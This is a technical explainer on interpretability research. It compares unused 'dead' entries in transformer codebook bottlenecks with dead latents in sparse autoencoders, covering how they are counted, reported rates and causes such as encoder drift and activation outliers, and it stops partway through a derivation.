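# Dead codes in interpretable transformer codebooks and dead latents in sparse autoencoders

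## How codebook bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders represent a hidden state

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. This list, called the token's activation vector or hidden state, contains the information the model has computed about the token so far. People can't interpret the raw numbers, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, try to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They hope each entry stands for one concept a person can name.

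A codebook bottleneck is part of the model itself. It replaces an activation vector with the sum of the k most similar vectors from a learned codebook, and later layers compute with that sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, usually trained on the activations of a finished model, that reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Codebook entries are called codes, and SAE entries are called latents, or features in many papers. Both codes and latents can stay inactive over long stretches of text, and researchers call those that do dead codes and dead latents.

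### Why the dictionary is larger than the layer

Neurons, the individual coordinates of the activation vector, don't work as the dictionary because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

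The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together.

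Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

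If something like it does carry over, there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features, which is the ordering given in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). A dictionary that matches this has to be wide (more entries than neurons) and sparse (few entries in use at a time). For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. Sparsity also helps in recovering the feature strengths. Thousands of strengths generally can't be recovered from 512 numbers, because there are more unknowns than equations, but they often can be if nearly all of them are zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs back to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

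### The codebook layer

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took vector quantization, a compression technique that replaces a vector with its closest match from a fixed list, and inserted it between the parts of a transformer. (The conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), appeared at ICML.) Their layer handles an activation vector a in four steps:

1. Layer norm shifts and rescales a so that its coordinates have mean zero and unit variance. Tamkin and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and stability.
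2. The layer computes the cosine similarity between a and every code c_i in the codebook, sim(a, c_i) = a·c_i / (|a||c_i|). This measures the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths.
3. It selects the k codes with the highest similarity.
4. It outputs the plain sum of those k codes, with no weights, in place of a.

By default the codebook holds C = 10,000 codes, and k ranges from 1 to about 100. The layer's output depends only on which k codes it selected, so it can transmit at most log₂ of the number of possible selections, which is 14 bits for k = 1, 91 bits for k = 8 and 804 bits for k = 100. By comparison, a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 bits. The accompanying Stanford AI Lab blog post describes the codebook as a specification of all the states a layer can be in.

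A transformer block contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feedforward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues placed codebook layers after the attention heads, after the MLP, or after both. In the attention version, each head has its own codebook, while in the MLP version, one codebook follows the feedforward network. The codebooks are applied before the outputs are added to the residual stream, so the stream itself never passes through one. Their largest model had 410 million parameters and 24 layers of 16 heads, so its attention version contains 384 codebooks.

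Training starts from an existing model and updates the model and the codebooks together, on the loss

L = L_LM + λ·L_MSE, with λ = 1.

L_LM is the language-modelling loss, the cross-entropy of the model's next-token predictions. L_MSE is the mean squared error between the codebook's output and its input. L_MSE is included because codes are selected by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so nothing in the selection step keeps code vectors from growing. In practice, they often grew until training became unstable. A stop-gradient on the input ensures that L_MSE pulls codes toward activations without also pulling activations toward codes. Tamkin and colleagues report that without the stop-gradient, L_MSE risked damaging the model's capabilities.

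A small change in the input a usually leaves the same k codes selected, so the output doesn't change and its true derivative with respect to a is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent would therefore send no signal to the layers before the codebook. The straight-through estimator works around this by treating the layer as the identity function in the backward pass only. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026), a paper on image models, describes the standard method as copying the gradient at the quantized vector directly to the continuous one. Among the codes, only the k selected ones receive gradients on that pass, because they form the output.

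The codebook bottleneck makes the model less accurate, but by far less than the bit counts would suggest. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the 410-million-parameter model predicted 50.5% of next tokens correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. With attention codebooks at k = 8, it predicted 46.7% correctly, about the same as a fine-tuned model of 160 million parameters. Accuracy was lower with MLP codebooks (42.5% at k = 100), but it rose to 48.5% when Tamkin and colleagues split the MLP's output into 16 chunks and gave each chunk a small codebook.

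Most of that success seems to depend on letting the model adapt. Freezing the model and training only the codebooks lowered accuracy on WikiText-103 from 46.2% in the matching full run to 31.2%, and also dropping the language-modelling loss lowered it to 28.4%. These ablations were not tuned exhaustively, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

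### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE normally leaves the model frozen. Researchers collect activation vectors x from one place in the model and train the SAE to reproduce them. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, which in slightly simplified notation reads

z_pre = W_enc(x − b) + b_enc

z = σ(z_pre)

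x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. The SAE subtracts a learned bias b from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with each row, and adds a bias for each latent. This gives each latent a pre-activation score. The nonlinearity σ sets most of these scores to zero and outputs z, the list of latent activations. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by that latent's activation, adds up the results, and adds b back to produce the reconstruction x̂.

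SAE variants differ mostly in σ and in the way they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero, and its training loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ includes an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations, to keep most of them at zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE passes a score through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent, sets it to zero otherwise, and pays a penalty on the number of active latents.

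TopK and JumpReLU both address a defect of the L1 penalty, which penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. The penalty therefore shrinks every active latent toward zero and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) gave this as one reason to adopt TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. JumpReLU needs the straight-through estimator for much the same reason a codebook does. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so its true gradient is zero, and they substitute an artificial gradient that is nonzero in a narrow window around the threshold.

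Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers the Qwen3 family of language models, still uses it as the main training method.

### Points and directions

A TopK SAE and a codebook both score every entry against the activation and keep the k highest-scoring ones, but they differ in what happens before and after that step.

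| | Codebook bottleneck | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an entry | cosine similarity; ignores the length of the activation | dot product plus bias; grows with the length |
| Vectors per entry | one, for matching and for output | two, an encoder vector and a decoder direction |
| Strength of an active entry | fixed | graded |
| Model under study | fine-tuned together with the codebook | usually frozen |
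| Training target | next-token prediction, plus reconstruction | reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty in some variants |

Tamkin and colleagues describe the contrast as one between features as points and features as directions. If a feature is a direction, the distance along it can express how strongly the feature is present, or how likely it is. They consider this flexibility a problem because an activation of 0.52 on some latent may mean either that the concept is weakly present or that the model is unsure of it. One direction can also represent several features. For example, if a later layer computes softmax(x, 2x − 1, 5x − 7) from a single strength x, the first output is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so low, medium and high values of x could represent three separate features.

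They also worried about "smuggling", where a network passes important information through many small activations that nobody examines. This concern was about the L1-trained SAEs of 2023. It applies less to TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which set every unselected activation to exactly zero.

A code, by contrast, is either present or absent. That makes it easier to search for and to switch on by hand, but a graded property such as sentiment has to be spread over several codes. Discrete codes can separate different uses of a word. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), which also reads concepts from a learned codebook, the word "entertainment" maps to one vector in a negative film review and another in a positive one.

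There is a good argument that a code will often stand for more than one concept. Before settling on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried training models whose activations were so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A codebook model at k = 1 trains on the same cross-entropy loss, so the argument should apply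 to codes too.

Tamkin and colleagues trained a small codebook model with k = 1 on random walks through a machine with 100 states, each written as two digits. Codes identified states with 97.1% precision on average, against 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall, even though an MLP layer had only 128 neurons and the model had to track several hundred combinations of state and digit. In later layers, however, several states often shared one code, and these states tended to have similar next-token predictions. Such sharing does little harm to the model's predictions, roughly as one would expect from the cross-entropy argument. SAEs train on squared reconstruction error instead, and Bricken and colleagues see less reason for entries to merge under that loss.

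### What happens to the part that the entries leave out

Neither method captures an activation vector completely, and what happens to the remainder differs between them. This is the most important difference when comparing their unused entries.

A codebook passes only the sum of k codes to the next computation and discards anything in the activation that this sum does not express. A reader who knows which codes were active therefore knows everything the codebook transmitted. However, the residual stream carries the results of earlier blocks around the codebook, so a concept that one head or MLP cannot express may still reach the output by another route, and fine-tuning gives the model a chance to find such routes. The active codes give a complete account of each bottleneck, but they describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

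An SAE runs alongside the model, which goes on computing with x while the reader sees the reconstruction, x̂ = Sae(x). Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct therefore stays in the model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines this gap as SaeError(x) = x − Sae(x) and studies it in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of openly available models. A linear function of x accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, so the error is not just random noise. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that there are large linear subspaces the SAE mostly fails to learn. They attribute part of the error to features for which the SAE has no latent yet.

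Feeding the model x̂ in place of x measures how much it relies on the part that x̂ leaves out. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, the share of loss recovered compared with setting the activations to zero. The compute comparison is more informative, because zeroing the activations damages a model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the older measure.

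### A two-dimensional example

Take four entries, e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), e₃ = (−1, 0) and e₄ = (0, −1), which form the same two opposite pairs that appeared in the toy model at 80% sparsity. Let the activation be (3, 1) and let k = 1. (The example skips layer norm, which in two dimensions would collapse nearly every vector to one of two points.)

The codebook layer compares the angle between the activation and each code. The activation has length √10 ≈ 3.16, and its cosine similarities with the four codes are 0.95, 0.32, −0.95 and −0.32. The layer selects e₁, the code with the highest similarity, and outputs (1, 0).

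The SAE in this example uses the same four vectors as encoder rows and decoder directions, with all biases at zero and TopK selection. The scores are 3, 1, −3 and −1. The SAE keeps only the 3, so its reconstruction is 3·e₁ = (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1).

Two further activations give the following:

| Activation | Codebook output | SAE reconstruction | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | e₁ = (1, 0) | 3·e₁ = (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
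| (1, 3) | e₂ = (0, 1) | 3·e₂ = (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| (−2, 1) | e₃ = (−1, 0) | 2·e₃ = (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the codebook model, the next computation receives (1, 0) whether the activation was (3, 1), (30, 10) or (3, −1). Training would stretch e₁ to a more typical length, but that length would be the same for every activation that selects it. In the model with the SAE, the next computation receives (3, 1) unchanged, so the second coordinate can affect the model's output even though no active latent represents it.

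Raising k to 2 lets the SAE reconstruct (3, 1) exactly, as 3·e₁ + 1·e₂, because it can scale each vector. The codebook can't scale its codes, so it outputs e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1) for both (3, 1) and (1, 3), which makes the two states indistinguishable at that layer.

The fourth entry, e₄, is never active in either method at either value of k, because none of the three activations points downward. It is therefore dead over these three tokens, but a fourth token with the activation (0, −2) would make it live.

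## How unused entries are counted, and how many there are

A count of dead entries holds only for the text it was measured on, as with e₄ in the two-dimensional example. Researchers have used texts that differ in length by a factor of a hundred, which partly explains why published shares of dead entries range from none to nearly all.

### What counts as dead

Tamkin and colleagues run the trained model on an evaluation set of 10,240 sequences of 128 tokens (about 1.31 million tokens) and call a code dead if the model never selects it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) similarly call an SAE latent dead if it never fires on their evaluation set.

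Others count over a running window during training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) treats a latent as dead if the SAE did not select it on any of the last 10 million activations. The April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of short research notes, also uses 10 million. Simon and colleagues count both ways, with a window of 256,000 examples during training and a final count on 100,000 held-out examples.

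A running window lets the training code identify which latents to repair, but it has two side effects. First, the SAE keeps changing during the window, so a latent that last fired nine million tokens ago still counts as live even if no input could activate it now. Second, no latent can count as dead until one full window has passed. In Li's runs, which lasted 200 million activations, the dead count was zero by definition for the first 10 million.

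### How the window turns a rare entry into a dead one

Suppose an entry fires on a fraction p of all tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

Silence therefore never shows that p is zero. It only makes large values of p implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a silence would have a 5% chance, so it solves e^(−pN) = 0.05:

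p = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

For the 1.31 million tokens of Tamkin and colleagues' evaluation set, this gives about 2.3 firings per million tokens. The same calculation for the other windows gives:

| Window (tokens) | Used by | 95% upper bound on the rate of a silent entry | Chance that an entry with a rate of one per million stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues, final count | 30 per million | 90% |
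| 256,000 | Simon and colleagues, during training | 12 per million | 77% |
| 1.31 million | Tamkin and colleagues | 2.3 per million | 27% |
| 10 million | Anthropic, Li | 0.3 per million | 0.005% |

An entry that fires once per million tokens is thus almost certainly dead by the shortest count and almost certainly live by the longest.

Real text makes the bounds looser, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for topics such as football and video games by searching for those that fire on more than half the tokens of some sequence. For such codes, the number of sequences matters more than the number of tokens. A code that never fires in 10,240 sequences could still represent a topic that appears in fewer than about 3 sequences in 10,000, and many real topics are that rare.

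### Live codes in the finite-state-machine model

The most detailed count for a codebook model comes from the random-walk experiment, whose finite-state machine has 100 two-digit states. The model has four layers with four attention heads each. Tamkin and colleagues put one codebook on every head and one on every MLP, which makes 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes, and set k = 1. These are the numbers of live codes they found on the evaluation set:

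| Layer | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | MLP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 49 | 11 | 186 |
| 1 | 293 | 367 | 657 | 460 | 1,027 | 2,804 |
| 2 | 1,482 | 3,071 | 1,103 | 1,499 | 943 | 8,098 |
| 3 | 690 | 282 | 315 | 1,233 | 247 | 2,767 |

In total, 13,855 of the 200,000 codes are live, or about 7%. The share of live codes in each codebook ranges from 0.1% to 31%, with a median of about 4%.

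Very little of this is due to the window. The evaluation set contains about 655,000 visits to states, or roughly 6,500 per state. Each state leads to ten others, so there are 1,000 possible steps between states, and each occurs about 645 times on average. A code that stood for any state, or for any pair of consecutive states, would have fired hundreds of times, so the silent codes are almost certainly unused on this data and not just rare.

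Many of the codes are dead because this task needs far fewer than 10,000. The first MLP is the clearest case. Attention and MLP run in parallel in this architecture, so the first MLP receives the current digit before any head has added information about earlier ones. Tamkin and colleagues found codes there that fire on each different digit. About ten codes are enough to represent ten digits, and the codebook has 11 live codes and 9,989 dead ones.

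Tamkin and colleagues report, without giving figures, that models that started with more codes than they needed ended up more accurate than models that started with fewer. They take this as a hint that dead codes play some role in optimization.

The table also describes the least accurate of the finite-state-machine models they compared. In the walks it generated, 63.65% of steps were valid, compared with 96.77% for the same transformer without codebooks. A model with codebooks of 2,000 codes on the attention heads alone reached 96.39%, and one with 20,000 codes per codebook and k = 128 reached 95.82%. Tamkin and colleagues published no live-code counts for these more accurate models, so the 7% figure may not be typical even for this task.

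### Codebook usage on natural text

For natural text, Tamkin and colleagues published a usage curve instead of a table. It ranks the codes of a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, by how often each fires on part of the training data. They describe the model as attention-only in the caption but as having both attention and MLP codebooks in the appendix. A few codes fire extremely often, and many hardly ever fire. The curve looks like a power law, and they compare it to Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words make up most of any text.

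When usage is this uneven, the dead share depends heavily on the window, and how heavily depends on how steeply usage falls. Take a codebook of 10,000 codes with k = 1, and suppose first that the code of rank r fires in proportion to 1/r. The rarest code then fires about once in 98,000 tokens, so practically all 10,000 codes would be live over 1.31 million tokens. Now suppose usage falls as 1/r². The expected number of live codes becomes:

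- about 430 over 100,000 tokens (96% dead)
- about 1,500 over 1.31 million tokens (85% dead)
- about 3,770 over 10 million tokens (62% dead)

These three figures describe the same codebook. Tamkin and colleagues do not give an exponent for their curve, so the share of dead codes can't be calculated from it.

Tamkin and colleagues published neither a table nor a curve of code usage for their largest model, which has 410 million parameters. Its attention version has 384 codebooks, with 3.84 million codes in total. They interpret some of these codes and steer the model with them, but how many the model uses is unknown. This gap matters because, of their models, this one is the most similar to those on which people train SAEs.

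### SAE counts in 2023 and 2024

From the start, SAE researchers had to deal with both dead latents and latents that fire very rarely. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent fires, the rare ones formed a separate group, which they called the ultralow density cluster. One of their SAEs had 4% dead latents and a further 7% in the cluster (Nanda, 2023, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*). In their widest SAEs, most latents ended up in the cluster. Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates* later described this as a barrier to making SAEs larger.

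Nanda repeated the experiment on an openly available one-layer model, with 16,384 latents and 2 billion training tokens. He found no dead latents, but about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the histogram of firing frequencies had two clearly separate humps. He could not make sense of what activated the rare latents. They also contributed almost nothing, since the share of the model's loss that the SAE recovered fell only from 92% to 91% without them.

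By the end of training, most of the cluster fired between about 30 and 100 times per million tokens. A latent at the bottom of that range fires about three times in 100,000 tokens and about 300 times in 10 million, so it would usually count as live even under the shortest window in the table above. A dictionary can therefore have a dead count of zero even if most of its latents rarely fire, which makes a frequency histogram more useful than a dead count. Nanda's repairs also affected his count. Every 120 million tokens, he re-initialized all latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, so silent latents did not stay silent for long.

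Nearly all of the cluster's latents had encoder vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average. On one input, 95% of them fired together, but their decoder directions varied widely. A second SAE with a different random seed found the same encoder direction, and when Nanda forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster formed along a different one.

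Anthropic offered an explanation in February 2024, which runs as follows:

1. Some neurons in the underlying model are weakly active over the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts a learned bias before encoding, so each of these neurons supplies a steady nonzero value to the encoder.
2. A latent that never finds a useful decoder direction only does harm when it fires, so gradient descent pushes its score down each time.
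3. This drives its weights on most neurons toward zero. On the weakly active neurons it does the opposite. A weight whose sign is opposite to the steady value lowers the score on every token, just as a more negative bias would, so those weights grow.
4. All the failed latents go through this process and end up pointing the same way.

Anthropic concluded that the cluster of ultra-low-frequency latents forms because the L1 penalty suppresses latents before they learn a useful direction. If so, these latents are essentially still in the process of dying.

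A commenter on Nanda's post reached a similar view by a different argument. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so a dying latent changes more slowly as it fires less, and its measured frequency depends mostly on when training stopped. If so, latents in the rare cluster should keep firing less often. Nanda's run doesn't fit this well, because the rare latents' frequency drifted upward from about 1.6 billion tokens onward. The balance between dead and ultra-rare latents also seems to vary by model. A follow-up comment reports that SAEs with the same training settings on a two-layer model had truly dead latents but few ultra-rare ones, although these SAEs were trained on the MLP's output instead of its neurons, which may have contributed to the difference.

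By April 2024, Anthropic had a new training recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead over 10 million samples, without any technique for reviving them. The team had scaled SAEs to single-digit millions of latents "without issues", whereas the 2023 recipe often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large widths. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes reporting this like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and the notes give no dead counts for wider SAEs. The 1% also includes only fully dead latents, which can leave out a lot, as Nanda's case shows.

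### Counts in 2026

The most systematic recent survey is by Simon and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64 on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. They used one layer from the middle of each model and tried a range of learning rates. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. They could train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model they tested, but on many protein and vision models even the best configuration left most latents dead. AuxK, an added loss that trains dead latents, helped in some cases but still left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst ones.

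Averages over a whole model can hide large differences between layers. With one fixed configuration, the share of dead entries for the protein model ESM3 fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the configuration didn't change, the cause has to lie in the activations, which the next section covers.

A count over 100,000 examples is enough to show that the language models have no dead latents, because a latent that fires within those examples also fires within any longer window that includes them. For the protein and vision models, a short window could in principle exaggerate the problem by counting rare latents as dead. Simon and colleagues checked this and found that the dead share levels off at around 100,000 examples in every kind of model. This is what one would expect if no input could activate most of the silent latents, since merely rare ones should keep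 turning up as the window grows.

The claim about language models is based on only one layer in each of three models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, all of which are small by current standards.

To study how changing one latent affects the latents at the next layer, Li trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 32 on two layers of a fourth small model, Pythia-70M, in eight runs. No run had more than 3 dead latents (0.02%) at any of the 14 checkpoints he recorded, and none had any at the first 12, through 51 million activations. His training included an auxiliary loss that acts on dead latents, so we can infer little from these counts about how many would have died without it.

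Dead latents still occur in SAE research. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and vary L0, the average number of active latents per input, from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the activation without the later ones, match the known features best but do worse when L0 is low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tentatively attribute the drop to dead latents.

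If they are right, neither surplus latents nor rare features can explain the dead latents. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so every latent could have its own feature. The rarest features fire on about one sample in 2,000, so a latent tracking one would fire about 50 times in 100,000 samples. That leaves a failure of training, which is also how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret dead latents in general.

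### Why the percentages do not compare

The figures of 93% dead codes and less than 1% dead latents come from conditions too different to show that codebooks leave far more of their dictionary unused than sparse autoencoders do.

Part of the difference is how often an entry gets the chance to fire. If k of n entries are active on each token, the average entry fires on k/n of the tokens. Multiplying by the window gives the average number of firings per entry:

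| Dictionary | Active entries per token | Window (tokens) | Average firings per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state-machine codebook, Tamkin and colleagues | 1 of 10,000 | 1.31 million | 131 |
| SAE, Simon and colleagues | 64 of 8,192 | 100,000 | 781 |
| SAE on a one-layer model, Anthropic, April 2024 | about 39 of 131,072 | 10 million | about 2,950 |
| SAE, Li | 32 of 16,384 | 10 million | about 19,500 |

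The average latent in Li's SAEs gets about 150 times as many firings within its window as the average code in the finite-state-machine model. The choice of k = 1 is also the least favourable one possible. The k best matches always include the single best match, so if one takes a fixed codebook and raises k, every live code stays live and others may join. (A model retrained with a larger k could still end up with fewer.)

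The size of the dictionary relative to the dimension of its vectors also matters. Each attention head in the finite-state-machine model outputs 32 numbers, so its codebook has more than 300 codes per dimension. Li's SAEs have 32 latents per dimension. The data differ even more. The finite-state-machine model's input uses ten digits, arranged by a machine with 100 states, while the language-model SAEs are applied to activations from ordinary text, where the number of things to represent is practically unlimited.

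An SAE is usually one dictionary for one place in the model, while the finite-state-machine model has five codebooks per layer. The same information can appear in several heads, as Tamkin and colleagues observed. A head with a narrow function leaves most of its 10,000 codes unused. Only 16% of the codes in layer 2 are live, but that is 8,098 codes, nearly as many as in an SAE of Simon and colleagues' size with no dead latents. Some of those codes may be duplicates across heads, so they may represent fewer than 8,098 concepts.

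A fair comparison would train a codebook and an SAE of equal size on the same layer of the same language model, with the same k and with repairs in both or neither. It would then plot the number of live entries against the number of tokens, since a single percentage can't distinguish rarely used entries from those that no input activates.

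## Why an entry stops being used

An entry that no input activates rarely recovers on its own, because both methods train only the entries in use. Its vector stays the same, so it can fire again only if something else changes.

### No gradient reaches an unused entry

A codebook layer's output y is the sum of the k selected codes, so the gradient for a code c_j is

∂L/∂c_j = Σ (∂L_LM/∂y + ∂L_MSE/∂y),

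where the sum runs over the tokens for which the layer selected c_j. If no token in the batch selected it, the sum is empty, and c_j gets no gradient from the language-modelling loss or the reconstruction loss. The cosine similarities decide which codes enter y, but no gradient flows through that decision. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, wouldn't revive a code either. It shortens the code without turning it, and cosine similarity ignores length.

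For one token, the reconstruction loss gives an SAE latent's decoder direction d_i and encoder row w_i the gradients

∂L/∂d_i = z_i · ∂L/∂x̂

∂L/∂w_i = h_i · (d_i · ∂L/∂x̂) · (x − b).

Here z_i is the latent's activation, and h_i is the slope of the nonlinearity, which is 1 for an active latent and 0 for one that ReLU or TopK has set to zero. Both are 0 for an inactive latent, so neither of its vectors changes.

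An SAE is trained on a frozen model, so only changes to its bias b and its live latents can affect whether a dead latent fires again. In a codebook model, fine-tuning also changes the activations, which could bring some back to a dead code but can also move them away from a live one.

### Encoder drift in codebooks

Every fine-tuning step changes the model's weights, so the same token produces a slightly different activation afterwards. Image-model researchers call this encoder drift. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun et al., 2026) describes it as the root cause of codebook collapse. *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026), from largely the same group, more cautiously calls it a key driver.

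Both papers study image autoencoders, not language models. In these, an encoder network turns an image into a grid of vectors, a codebook replaces each vector with the nearest code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the codes. Their argument is easiest to follow with one vector per image and one image per training step:

1. The first image's vector selects code A. Code A moves toward that vector, and the encoder's weights change.
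2. All images share the encoder, so this change also moves the second image's vector, which used to select code B.
3. No vector selected B in this step, so B stays where it was.
4. If the second vector has moved far enough, another code is now closer to it than B.
5. Once B has lost all its vectors in this way, it receives no more gradient and falls further behind as the encoder keeps moving.

*NSVQ* adds a feedback loop to the explanation. Let ε be the difference between the selected code and the encoder's vector. The straight-through estimator makes the gradient at the encoder's vector off by roughly Hε, where H is the curvature of the decoder's loss. Dead codes leave fewer codes to cover the same vectors, so ε grows and the encoder's gradients become less accurate. Lu and colleagues argue that this causes more drift, which is plausible, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it because a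 less accurate gradient is not necessarily larger.

Two experiments in *NSVQ* support the basic mechanism. One trained an ordinary autoencoder until it converged, placed the codes at the centres of clusters of the autoencoder's vectors, and then continued training with the codebook inserted. Usage fell even with this good initialization, so bad starting positions can't be the whole explanation.

In the other experiment, they multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10 and left the other settings alone. At higher rates, the encoder drifted more, vectors switched codes more often, and codebook usage collapsed. They then repeated the runs with two protections: a loss that also moves unselected codes, and a step that replaces inactive ones. Drift and switching still increased with the learning rate, but usage stayed nearly stable. Drift therefore seems to do harm mainly when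 unselected codes can't follow it.

The evidence from batch size is weaker. *Beyond Stationarity* predicts that larger batches reduce collapse because more codes move at each step, and Lu and colleagues got better reconstructions with larger batches. But reconstruction quality is only an indirect sign of how many codes are in use, and it may have improved because larger batches also make gradients less noisy.

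In a language model, the rarest codes should be the most exposed to drift. Tamkin and colleagues used batches of 64 to 256 sequences, and their WikiText-103 sequences have 1,024 tokens, so each step covers about 65,000 to 262,000 tokens. A code that fires once per million tokens would receive an update only every 4 to 15 steps. It could lose its tokens between updates if the activations move far enough, but the image experiments can't show whether they move that far in a language model.

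Drift could be larger or smaller than in the image models. The image models are trained with a commitment loss, which pulls the encoder's vectors toward the codes they select. Tamkin and colleagues' stop-gradient removes any such pull, so no term in their loss directly keeps activations near the codes. In a transformer with a codebook at every layer, the input to a later codebook can also jump when an earlier one selects a different code, which can't happen in an image model with a single codebook. However, their models start from trained weights, which should limit drift, and they select codes by cosine similarity, which ignores changes in an activation's length. Comparing the number of live codes between otherwise identical runs, with the model frozen in one and training in the other, would show how much drift matters.

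### A large mean activation in sparse autoencoders

Drift can't explain dead latents in an SAE trained on a frozen model. Simon and colleagues found that in the badly affected models, most latents were dead before the first training step.

They traced this to coordinates of the activation vector that have nearly the same large value on every token. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that coordinate is +0.01 gets 10 added to its score on every token and always fires, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets 10 subtracted and never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that coordinate respond to what the token contains.

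In general, if μ is the mean activation over all tokens and the biases start at zero, a latent's pre-activation score splits into two parts:

z_i = w_i·μ + w_i·(x − μ).

The first part is a constant shift, and the second is a signal that varies from token to token. In the two-dimensional example, the three activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, 1) have the mean (2/3, 5/3). The unused latent e₄ = (0, −1) has a shift of −5/3, and its signals on the three tokens are 2/3, −4/3 and 2/3. No signal is large enough to offset the shift, so the score is negative on all three tokens.

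Subtracting the mean would remove the shift and leave only the signals. With k = 1, e₄ would still be dead, because another latent has a higher score on each token. With k = 2, it would be active on the first and third tokens. The example thus shows both ways a TopK SAE's latent can be dead. Its score may never be positive (death by ReLU), or it may sometimes be positive but never among the k highest (death by TopK).

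### Calculating the death rates

Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents that start out dead from a single number, the outlier severity γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For death by ReLU, the steps are:

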